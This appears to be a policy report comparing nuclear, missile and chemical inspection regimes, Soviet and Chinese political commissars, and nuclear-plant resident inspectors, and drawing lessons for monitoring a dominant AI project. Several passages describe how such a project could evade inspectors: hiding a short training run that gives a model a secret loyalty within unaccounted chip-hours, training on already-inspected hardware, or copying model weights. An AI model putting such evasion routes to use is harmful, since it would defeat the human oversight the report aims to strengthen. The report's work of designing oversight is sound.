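An 84% risk of getting caught would deter most governments, but that figure depends heavily on the number of false items. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need to open 37 containers if there are five false items and 90 if there is only one. If inspectors recognise a false item only half the time they see one, opening 30 containers gives a 56% chance of detection instead of 84%.

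### What Iraq hid at inspected sites

Random checks can only find false items on the list a country supplies, and Iraq left its bomb programme off its list. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they always found it there. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the centre, and they secretly used an inspected reactor to make a few grams of plutonium.

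After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq with much wider powers than before found calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The Manhattan Project had used them at Oak Ridge, but other countries had long abandoned them as wasteful, so Western analysts weren't looking for them. In June 1991 a team photographed a convoy of lorries taking the parts away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

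After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could stop it. The war interrupted the work. The accounts had been accurate up to that point, but inspectors could learn little from them about what the government would do next.

The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, which led in 1997 to a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency wanted to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. Countries that accept the protocol must declare more, including uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can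 also wipe surfaces for dust, and a few particles may reveal enrichment years after the machines are gone.

These rights would have made Tuwaitha much harder to use. But a country can decline the protocol or stop applying it, and according to the glossary, the agency cannot give absolute assurance.

### Resident inspectors at two missile factories

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles, and inspectors from the other side counted them, watched their destruction and returned at short notice to look for any that remained. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, and a photograph in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows the two team leaders signing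 the inspection report.

The treaty also let each side station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's factories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The American inspectors went to a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, that had assembled the SS-20. The plant still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage, so a closed canister leaving the plant could have held either missile. The Soviet inspectors went to the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for American missiles that the treaty banned.

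At both plants, inspectors could patrol the perimeter and examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to enter the workshops. At Votkinsk, the Americans could have up to eight canisters a year opened and could X-ray others. These checks let them tell one missile from the other without learning much about how the plant built either.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had previously let foreigners watch a weapons plant around the clock. The Soviet Union had refused on-site inspections for decades because it feared the inspectors would be spies, a former inspector recalls in The American Conservative. American managers worried too. All employees at Magna were trained in the treaty and in security precautions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nearly every right was reciprocal, so if one side restricted the other's inspectors,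 its own inspectors would probably face the same restriction.

Stationing 30 Americans at Votkinsk required far more than paying their salaries. Soviet engineers built housing, offices and inspection buildings for them, and the US government hired a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, to help staff the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes frequent meetings in the first weeks between the team's leaders and plant officials about construction, equipment and the treatment of inspectors. The worst dispute came in March 1990, when Soviet officials objected to the X-ray scanner and sent missiles out without a scan, and diplomats had to settle the matter.

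Neither side caught the other smuggling out a banned missile. The monitoring may have deterred smuggling, or neither government may have wanted to try, since both had already decided to give these missiles up. The case is better evidence that rivals can tolerate resident inspectors for years, provided the inspectors have a narrow question to answer and each government has inspectors at the other's gate. A dominant AI project could not offer its rivals an equivalent exchange, because they would have no comparable project for its observers to visit.

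Many of the two governments' missiles stood on allies' territory, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that inspections there required the allies' consent. An AI consortium with data centres in several countries would need similar consent before inspections could begin.

### Disarmament and espionage in Iraq

Iraq had no such choice after its defeat. In April 1991, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Inspectors could in principle go anywhere at any time. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

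UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme largely through paperwork. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it admitted loading them into weapons only after the official who had run its weapons programmes defected. In 1996 UNSCOM had the main production plant, Al-Hakam, demolished.

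UNSCOM never established what weapons Iraq had left. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it couldn't later prove they were gone. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. The inspectors had done better than they or their critics knew, but could not show it. An AI project that deleted a forbidden model without witnesses would leave even more doubt, because somebody could have kept a copy.

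UNSCOM also eavesdropped on Iraqi security units to learn how they hid weapons. Some inspectors carried radio scanners from Israeli intelligence in their backpacks, according to Time. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so their conversations also revealed his movements. Scott Ritter, who led this work, said in a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum that his team threw such information away. He also said the United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998.

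Gellman (1999) reported a separate operation in which American intelligence services placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's inspection teams for three years to spy on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM's leaders said they knew nothing about it. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that the operation's purpose had nothing to do with finding banned weapons.

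In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. Former inspectors told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that intercepts from the inspections had helped choose some of the targets. The spying gave Iraq a good reason to refuse further cooperation, though it did not cause Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM, which had begun in 1991. UN weapons inspectors stayed out of the country for almost four years, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body.

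Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. His inspectors were UN employees, whereas most of UNSCOM's staff had been lent by governments that continued to pay them. Both rules would suit an AI project with observers from several countries. They would reduce the risk of spying but couldn't remove it, because an observer could secretly work for someone else, and leaving with knowledge of a training method is easier than smuggling in a radio scanner.

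### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, brought inspectors into ordinary commercial plants. Companies feared for their trade secrets, so the negotiators developed managed access, a set of limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Where the convention's rules on managed access apply, the host may

- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log computers off
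- limit a chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present
- have inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only particular inspectors to a sensitive area.

A host that withholds something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation. Without this duty, a host could conceal a violation by putting a cover over a machine.

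By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. They were less successful with undeclared ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors later found gaps in its declaration, and investigators blamed its forces for further chemical attacks.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that member's territory. The governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence to identify the right place, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. They might well find nothing, because the host can keep them outside the site's perimeter for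 up to 108 hours after they reach the country. When Britain accused Russia of the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, it asked the convention's inspectors to identify the poison but did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory.

A right to inspect may deter cheating even if nobody uses it, but hosts may also learn that nobody will use it. The members of an AI project could avoid this by making short-notice visits routine, so that requesting one would not amount to an accusation.

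Biological weapons were harder to control. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would expose companies' trade secrets and biodefence work without catching determined cheats. Other disputes, including one over export controls, were also obstacles to agreement.

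The objection about cheats was serious. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, and the tanks that make vaccines can also make weapons. The Pentagon had recently built a small germ factory in Nevada in secret, using parts on open sale, which showed how easily someone could hide such work. But officials also would not have wanted foreign inspectors to find that project.

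### What an inspector could count in an AI project

Nuclear accounting has a fairly close equivalent in computing power. The other regimes offer partial equivalents, mostly for equipment and records.

| Regime | What inspectors counted or sampled | Closest equivalent in an AI project | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Kilograms of material, seals, dust | Chips and the hours they run | Computing leaves no dust, and hours don't show what a run trained |
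| INF Treaty | Missiles, launchers, large vehicles at a gate | Chips entering a data centre, large transfers of data leaving it | The project can use a model without moving it |
| UNSCOM | Weapons, imports, documents | Purchases, logs, interviews | Staff can copy or delete a model in minutes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Listed chemicals, munitions | Tests for abilities on an agreed list | A new ability may not be on the list |
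| Draft biological protocol | Declared laboratories and equipment | Declared research teams and their models | Permitted and forbidden research can look alike |

Suppose a project has 100,000 chips, which can run for 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records of training, ordinary use and idle time add up to 97% of that, 2.16 million chip-hours are missing, equal to 3,000 chips running all month. That gap is too small to hide a forbidden training run that needs 20 million chip-hours, but it could easily hide a short extra round of training that gives an existing model a secret loyalty. Such accounts can therefore limit the size of a secret run, but they can't rule out a small one that matters.

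Inspectors could also examine a random sample of training runs. The calculation for containers would apply exactly, with the same weaknesses. If a project had one forbidden run among a hundred, opening 30 records would give inspectors a 30% chance of choosing it. They would also have to recognise it from records that the project's staff had written. Sampling in proportion to the computing power used would help with large runs, but not with small ones.

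Models are more like bacteria than plutonium. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, but a single copy of a model is enough, and its holder can make as many more as they can store. Counting authorised copies would show how many places a thief could steal the model from, but could not prove that no other copies exist. A seal would only work if it covered every machine that could hold or send the weights. Hardware and cryptographic methods might eventually do this.

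An AI project could escape notice in both of the ways Iraq did. It could train models in an undeclared data centre, though a very large one would be visible to satellites and electricity suppliers. It could also do undeclared work on chips that inspectors already visit, which is closer to what Iraq did at Tuwaitha and probably the more serious risk. To rule that out, inspectors would need code and logs that also reveal the training method, which is the central difficulty in Coe and Vaynman's model. Inspectors at Votkinsk avoided that difficulty by monitoring the factory gate, because a missile was no use until it left, but an AI model can help design its successor without leaving the building.

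### Iran and the difference between detecting and responding

Inspectors usually know at once when a host refuses to let them in. Governments may then take years to respond, or disagree about whether to respond at all.

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, mainly over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft later joined the attacks. The agency withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, and that inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer say where any of it is. The attacks badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but they also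 left outsiders without most of what they had known about the material.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency returned to some of the undamaged ones later in 2025, but since February 2026 they have visited only the power plant at Bushehr. The agency doesn't know the precise location of one of the four declared enrichment plants. It has had to rely on satellite pictures. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles carried.

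In June 2026, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead after a preliminary agreement to end a new war that had begun in February. But in November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. At the end of that month, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand access to the other threatened or damaged sites until it condemned the attacks (*Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, Republic World, 2026).

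Iran also says that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets, a position that Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* presents sympathetically. The events in Iraq in 1998 make this fear reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain Iran's refusal. The June 2025 attacks left 13 declared facilities untouched, yet inspectors have had no access to the ten outside Bushehr since February 2026. A country that wanted to hide its uranium would give the same reason for refusing, so outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

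The IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the board had postponed this mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, have sided with Iran. The three countries said in a joint statement that inspections could fully resume only after attacks and threats ended (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

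The United States had a similar problem with Russia under the INF Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, and American officials later discovered a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, through intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that they gave Russia the names of companies that made the missile and the coordinates of its tests. Russia denied the violation, and better evidence would hardly have changed that. In 2019 the United States left the treaty, which released Russia from it too.

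An AI consortium could agree in advance on penalties that take effect unless its members vote to stop them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had such a provision, which let any of the main parties bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September despite Russian and Chinese opposition. More than a year later, Iran was keeping inspectors out of every declared facility except Bushehr.

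## Political commissars and Communist Party committees

Communist parties have placed loyalty observers, who check political obedience, inside armies since 1918 and inside companies more recently. An army cannot refuse observers sent by its own government, whereas Iran could keep nuclear inspectors out because they came from an international agency.

### How a loyalty observer controls an organisation

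A loyalty observer usually has four kinds of influence. He reports through the party, so the commander he works beside cannot block or soften his reports. Orders may need his signature before they take effect. He has a say in promotions. He also gives political instruction, which teaches the party's views and shows him who resists them.

Leon Trotsky, who was building the Red Army, described the commissar's job in an order, *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (April 1918). The army needed experienced officers, but many of those available had served the tsar and might change sides. So each worked beside a commissar, a trusted revolutionary who received the same reports and countersigned his orders. An order from a military council was valid only if at least one commissar had signed it.

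On paper, commissars had little authority over the fighting. A commissar's signature meant only that an order had a military purpose, not a counter-revolutionary one. If he thought the order was foolish, he had to let it stand and report his objection to a higher council. He could cancel it only if he had grounds to believe its author was acting against the revolution. Once he had signed, he had to make sure soldiers obeyed, and he faced prosecution if he knowingly tolerated disobedience.

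This division of work is sensible, but it requires the commissar to distinguish a bad order from a treacherous one. A commander who orders a retreat may want to save his troops or to let the enemy through, and the written order would be the same. The commissar also has reason to suspect treachery, because the party will blame him if he misses a traitor. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, early commissars could veto commanders' orders although they usually lacked military competence, and professional officers resented the interference. An observer who could stop only "unsafe" work in an AI project would face a similar problem, because almost any work on a very capable model might be unsafe.

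### Dual command and single command in the Red Army

Under dual command, a commander and a commissar share authority over the same unit. The Soviet Union introduced and abandoned this system three times in 24 years. By 1924 it was training its own officers, and that year it began to put commissars under the commanders. Commissars regained equal rank in 1937, while Stalin was purging the officer corps.

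The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which issued the state's decrees, restored single command in August 1940. In *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), it explained that commissars had fulfilled their basic tasks and that commanders had grown stronger. Another reason was probably that the Red Army had fought very badly in the war against Finland, which had ended five months earlier, though the Presidium did not mention the war.

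Commissars returned within four weeks of the German invasion in June 1941. The Presidium's stated reason, in *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), was that war had complicated commanders' work and they needed help. A commissar now shared full responsibility for his unit's military tasks, which Trotsky had left to the commander. He was supposed to strengthen the commander's authority and also keep "rigid control" over whether the unit carried out orders from above. Doing both is hard because soldiers can see that somebody is checking their commander. The decree did not mention the army's enormous losses that summer, which had given Stalin new reasons to distrust his generals.

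In October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the Presidium abolished commissars again. *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), more candid than the earlier decrees, traces the system to distrust of the old officers. It argues that commanders have since proved their loyalty in battle and warns that commissars could become "a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops". Commanders took responsibility for everything, including political work. Some commissars became their deputies, and others became commanders.

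The decrees suggest that Soviet leaders gave commissars more power when they doubted their officers and less when they needed the army to fight better. In 1941 and 1942 they had both concerns, and it is harder to say which one drove their decisions. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* also links distrust of the army to the power of political officers in present-day Russia, where they are taking on more military work. A government that came to distrust an AI project after an accident or a leak might likewise rush to give its observers more power before anyone had worked out how they should use it.

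### What political officers did to initiative and fighting power

The political deputies who replaced commissars remained until the end of the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) describes a hierarchy of party bodies that reached down to companies of soldiers. According to RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966), officers had to accept criticism from party officials and even from subordinates, and political assessments left them unsure of their standing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four sources of authority in each unit, including the secret police.

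Colton's *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979) argued that the party's bodies inside the army were poor instruments of control, and that political officers generally acted as their commanders' allies. In his view, the interests that the army shared with the party kept it from rebelling. Most Western scholars instead saw the party and the army as rivals and thought that these controls kept the army obedient.

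A political deputy lived with the unit and shared its reputation, so a report of poor discipline would reflect on him as well. This gave him a reason to help the commander fix the problem quietly or hide it. Professional regulators who work on site run the same risk of capture.

The relationship between commanders and political officers also changed over time. *Of Horses and Men*, part of a history of the Red Army, describes commanders between the wars as often at the mercy of political commissars. *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations* finds real confrontation in the early 1920s, then growing cooperation as Soviet officers came to share the regime's values. In East Germany, the two groups were never as hostile to each other as they had been in the Soviet Union.

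*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) points out that many of the skills that win wars would also help soldiers carry out a coup. A ruler who fears his own officers more than a foreign enemy may therefore accept a weaker army, promoting loyal officers over able ones, restricting training and stopping units from sharing information. In the armies Talmadge considers well organised for war, by contrast, soldiers never receive orders from two different commanders.

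Political interference doesn't always weaken an army, however. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011) compares North and South Vietnam, which had similar populations and levels of development, and whose leaders both interfered heavily in their armies. Northern leaders used their influence to promote competent officers and demand realistic training, and their army fought better. The South's 1st Division, which Southern leaders treated more like a Northern unit, fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. The study covers two pairs of countries, so it can't show how much each practice matters. But it suggests that observers in an AI project would do the most harm if they influenced promotions or kept teams from talking to each other.

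Lyall and Zhukov (2023) studied the Red Army's use of violence and threats against its own soldiers, using monthly data on 1,048 rifle divisions between 1941 and 1945. Coercion reduced desertion and early surrender, but it also reduced initiative and acts of bravery, and more soldiers died or were wounded. These results concern coercion in general, so they don't isolate the effect of commissars. An AI researcher who feared her observers might similarly follow every rule but not report a fault that nobody had asked about.

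### Evidence that political officers prevent coups

The best argument for loyalty observers is that they seem to do their main job, which is preventing coups. Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, examined dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts. They were not especially effective at defeating an attempt that had already begun.

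Coup plotters have to sound out other officers, and a political officer who lives in the barracks may hear of it. He can then warn the regime through the party before the coup begins. But political officers are scattered across many units and don't form a fighting force, so they can do little to stop a coup once the fighting starts. Separate security forces can fight the plotters but are less likely to notice them.

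Mozambique introduced political officers in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and then went more than 40 years without another attempt, despite a long civil war. But its ruling party may have had other ways of keeping the army content. The statistical evidence has a similar weakness, because governments choose whether to have political officers. Parties organised enough to run such a system may be harder to overthrow anyway, and many also have a secret police.

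Colton's findings don't necessarily contradict Matthews's. A political officer might hide his commander's poor training record and still report a plot, since he could be shot for keeping quiet about it.

A group that wanted to seize power with an AI project's models would also need help, perhaps from engineers who could disable the logs. Observers in several teams might hear about the plot early, but they would still need someone outside the project who could act quickly on a warning, for example by cutting off the project's electricity.

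Observers of this kind offer no protection against the people who receive their reports. The men who tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. If a president wanted to misuse an AI project, observers who answered only to him would help him by identifying the employees likely to object.

### Commissars and party committees in China

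In China's People's Liberation Army, commanders and commissars still share leadership. In a regiment or larger unit, the two have equal rank and belong to a party committee that makes major decisions collectively. The commander then directs military operations, while the commissar handles political work, including personnel matters and discipline. This arrangement doesn't determine how well the army fights. Talmadge notes that the army performed very well against the United States in 1950 and India in 1962, but rather poorly against Vietnam in 1979.

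Companies have party organisations too. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for party activities, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. In state firms, the party organisation also discusses major business decisions. In 2015 the party began a campaign to have state firms write its role into their charters, and in 2017 the agency that supervises these firms published ten model clauses.

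Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, searched the records of 3,446 nonfinancial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen to see which had adopted such clauses by the end of 2018. About 90% of state firms had, although the policy was mandatory for all of them. Nearly 6% of private firms, which the policy didn't cover, had also adopted them. The table shows how often firms that changed their charters included some of the main clauses.

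| Clause | State firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has an internal party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The firm has a party discipline committee | 75.8% | 22.1% |
| The chairman is also the party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

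About two-thirds of all listed state firms had promised that the board would consult the party committee, compared with about 2% of all listed private firms. Most private firms that adopted any clauses chose only symbolic ones, which Lin and Milhaupt interpret mainly as a way to show loyalty. Private firms with politically connected directors or chief executives were nearly three percentage points more likely to adopt clauses, a large difference given an average adoption rate of 6%.

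Outside owners could slow the party down. State firms with large minority shareholders were less likely to change their charters, and those also listed in Hong Kong or abroad accepted fewer of the intrusive clauses. In January 2017, shareholders in Tianjin Real Estate Development blocked an amendment that needed a two-thirds majority. The supervising agency suspended similar votes at firms where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares, and the company passed its amendment almost unanimously that May. An AI project's outside investors might therefore delay a government that wanted political control, but they probably couldn't stop it.

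These figures measure what charters contain, which may differ from what party committees do. A committee may dominate a firm whose charter barely mentions it, or approve every decision at a firm whose charter gives it a formal right to comment. The data also stop a year before December 2019, when the party first called on private firms to set up internal committees. Only 16% of information technology firms in the sample had adopted any clauses, but that is a poor guide to China's leading AI developers. Lin and Milhaupt studied firms listed on mainland exchanges, and Alibaba and Tencent, which both build large AI models, are listed elsewhere.

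### Golden shares and seats on the board

The Chinese state has a more direct way to influence some of these companies from inside, without nationalising them or passing a new law. State-linked funds have bought stakes of about 1% in Tencent and several Alibaba subsidiaries (Wang 2026, *Market Governance, Power Rebalancing, and Signaling*). These "golden shares" come with board seats or a veto over important decisions, which an ordinary shareholder with 1% would not have.

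A government could use the same device to watch a dominant AI project that was still a private company. The government's director could learn about a planned training run before it began and, with a veto, could block it. The idea isn't confined to China. Wang mentions, as a limited parallel, the special rights that the US government kept when Nippon Steel bought US Steel. But an instruction given in a private board meeting may never become known, so companies and citizens may be unable to challenge it in court as they could a public rule.

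Investors in Chinese companies may not know who represents the party. Lin and Milhaupt argued in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the companies should disclose which directors also hold posts on internal party committees, because this would help investors judge the party's influence. An AI project could publish the same information about its observers, including who appoints and pays them.

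### How a safety observer could become a loyalty observer

An observer whose job is to find out whether an AI project is dangerous could have the same office and access as a commissar, but the terms of the job would be different.

| | Loyalty observer | Safety observer |
|---|---|---|
| Serves | The ruling party | The project's members, a regulator or the public |
| Looks for | Disobedience | Dangerous systems and false claims |
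| Authority over the work | May countersign, veto or share command | Reports, and can ask an outside body to stop the work |
| Influence on careers | Helps decide promotions | None |
| Reports to | The party, in secret | Several bodies, with a public version |

A government could change these terms without replacing anyone. Suppose it appoints observers to look for secret loyalties in a project's models. They read the models' instructions and hear employees' complaints in confidence. After a leak, the government asks them which employees have been talking to journalists. It then starts consulting them about promotions to sensitive posts, and later classifies their reports. By this point they are doing most of a commissar's job. They might also end up using their methods for detecting secret loyalties to test whether the models are loyal to the government.

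An observer could certify that a model's instructions don't secretly favour one person, much as Trotsky's commissar certified that an order had no hidden political purpose. If a legislature, a court and the project's other members all received that certificate, the government couldn't easily suppress an observer's refusal to sign. In a consortium, however, each state might treat the observer it appointed as its own loyalty observer. This is another reason for a joint body to employ the observers, as the UN employed Blix's inspectors.

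The project's founding agreement could bar observers from assessing employees' opinions or advising on promotions. It would also have to settle what happens when an observer objects. Under Trotsky's rule for ordinary disagreements, the order stands while the objection goes to a higher council. This avoids dual command, but it would be too slow if the objection concerned a model about to gain access to the internet. To handle such emergencies without making the observer a second manager, the agreement could let her impose a single pause of perhaps two days, after which work would resume unless the outside body extended it.

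## Resident inspectors in nuclear plants, banks and fishing fleets

For decades, regulators have stationed inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks and aboard fishing boats. Their job resembles that of a safety observer in an AGI project much more closely than a commissar's does. They fail in three main ways: an inspector may fail to notice or understand a problem, she may understand it and keep quiet, or she may report it to superiors who act too late.

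### Daily work at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, counts 119 of them at 57 locations, about 4% of the commission's staff. The NRC says they visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks and watch the operators work.

Two federal rules for resident inspectors at nuclear plants would also suit an AGI project. Inspectors who pass the usual identity and radiation checks must get the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless she asks them to.

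NRC's inspection manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A qualified inspector should normally be there every working day, with no gap longer than three working days. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, at times plant staff can't predict. That minimum is less than 1% of all night, weekend and holiday hours, so inspectors see little of what night crews do. Inspectors choose what to examine by how dangerous a fault would be, which NRC explicitly prefers to random sampling.

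Congress raised two concerns early on, after a 1980 report on the programme. A single resident might not know enough about every part of a plant, and frequent contact with plant staff might make residents less objective (NRC, 1999). The commission responded by setting qualification requirements and limiting the length of postings. Residents usually live near the plant, but the agency discourages them from joining social activities with its employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*, 2022). They also inspect other plants, which the NRC describes as another way to keep them objective (NRC, *Resident Inspector*).

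### What the residents at Davis-Besse knew

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, they found it by chance. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin liner not designed to hold the pressure. If the liner had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

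The plant had two resident inspectors. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the congressional watchdog GAO, describes signs of the leak that the NRC or these inspectors could have followed up.

| Sign | Why nobody pursued it |
|---|---|
| After a repair in 1999, coolant still leaked at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, up from about 0.06 | The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before | The plant made cleaning a routine task |
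| Rust particles collected in the filters of the radiation monitors | Inspection reports treated them as a distraction for plant staff |
| Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid on the lid | Neither resident recalled seeing them, and both said they would have expected the plant to clean the lid |

The resident inspectors were on site and knew about most of the symptoms, but they did not know that these could mean a corroding lid. They therefore did not fully pass them on to specialists who might have recognised the problem. The regional office knew some of the facts but sent no extra inspectors. A senior engineering post responsible for Davis-Besse was vacant for months at a time, and the region was busy with plants that had worse records.

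Davis-Besse had a good record partly because of weak inspection. The NRC considered its owner a good performer, so it asked fewer questions and was less likely to discover anything that would change its opinion. A new oversight system in 2000 also kept problems out of inspection reports if they seemed minor on their own. The 2026 manual still tells inspectors to leave the tracking of minor findings to the plant, although they may consider these findings in a twice-yearly review of trends. Observers in an AGI project would do better to keep their own list of small oddities, such as gaps in logs or unexplained use of chips, and show it regularly to outside specialists.

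NRC headquarters made a separate mistake. After another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked Davis-Besse and similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February, even though their own estimate of the risk exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had barely documented its reasoning.

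According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, an NRC task force made 51 recommendations afterwards, and senior managers endorsed all but two. The agency trained inspectors to recognise boric acid damage and required more thorough examinations of reactor lids. But it rejected GAO's advice to develop better ways to spot declining safety early and to write guidance on when to shut a plant down. The training should help inspectors catch the next corroded lid, but it would help less with a fault nobody has seen before, which is the kind observers of a new AI system would mainly have to worry about.

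### Longer postings and fewer inspections since 2025

The NRC has doubled the limit on a resident inspector's posting from five years to ten. It raised the limit to seven years in 1998 and acknowledged then that its budget was the reason (NRC, 1998). In September 2025 it approved ten years, and Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, gave the reason as continued difficulty in filling the posts. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, pointed out that residents live in the communities around their plants, so the seven-year limit forced them to move at least that often.

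The NRC's comparison with other agencies offered some reassurance. Most of the Department of Energy's facility representatives stay at one site for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose residents' job is most similar, dropped its limit on how long they can stay at a site in 2022 because it struggled to recruit. None of the agencies was concerned about objectivity, but this is weak evidence because an agency whose inspectors had grown too close to their hosts might well not be concerned.

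A formal limit can easily fail to serve its purpose, as in a case investigated by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). A resident finished a posting, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the same company, and then became a resident at that company's neighbouring plant. The investigators found that this broke no rule. In 2024 the NRC had even allowed repeat postings at the same plant with no break between them, but the 2026 manual normally requires at least four years of other work first.

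The same report describes deference to industry among senior NRC managers, whom posting limits don't cover. In August 2019, industry representatives asked these managers in a private meeting to halt experiments on electrical fires, and a manager stopped them that day. The NRC later repeated the experiments under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. Rotating resident inspectors does little good if the companies they inspect can get their way by appealing to the inspectors' superiors.

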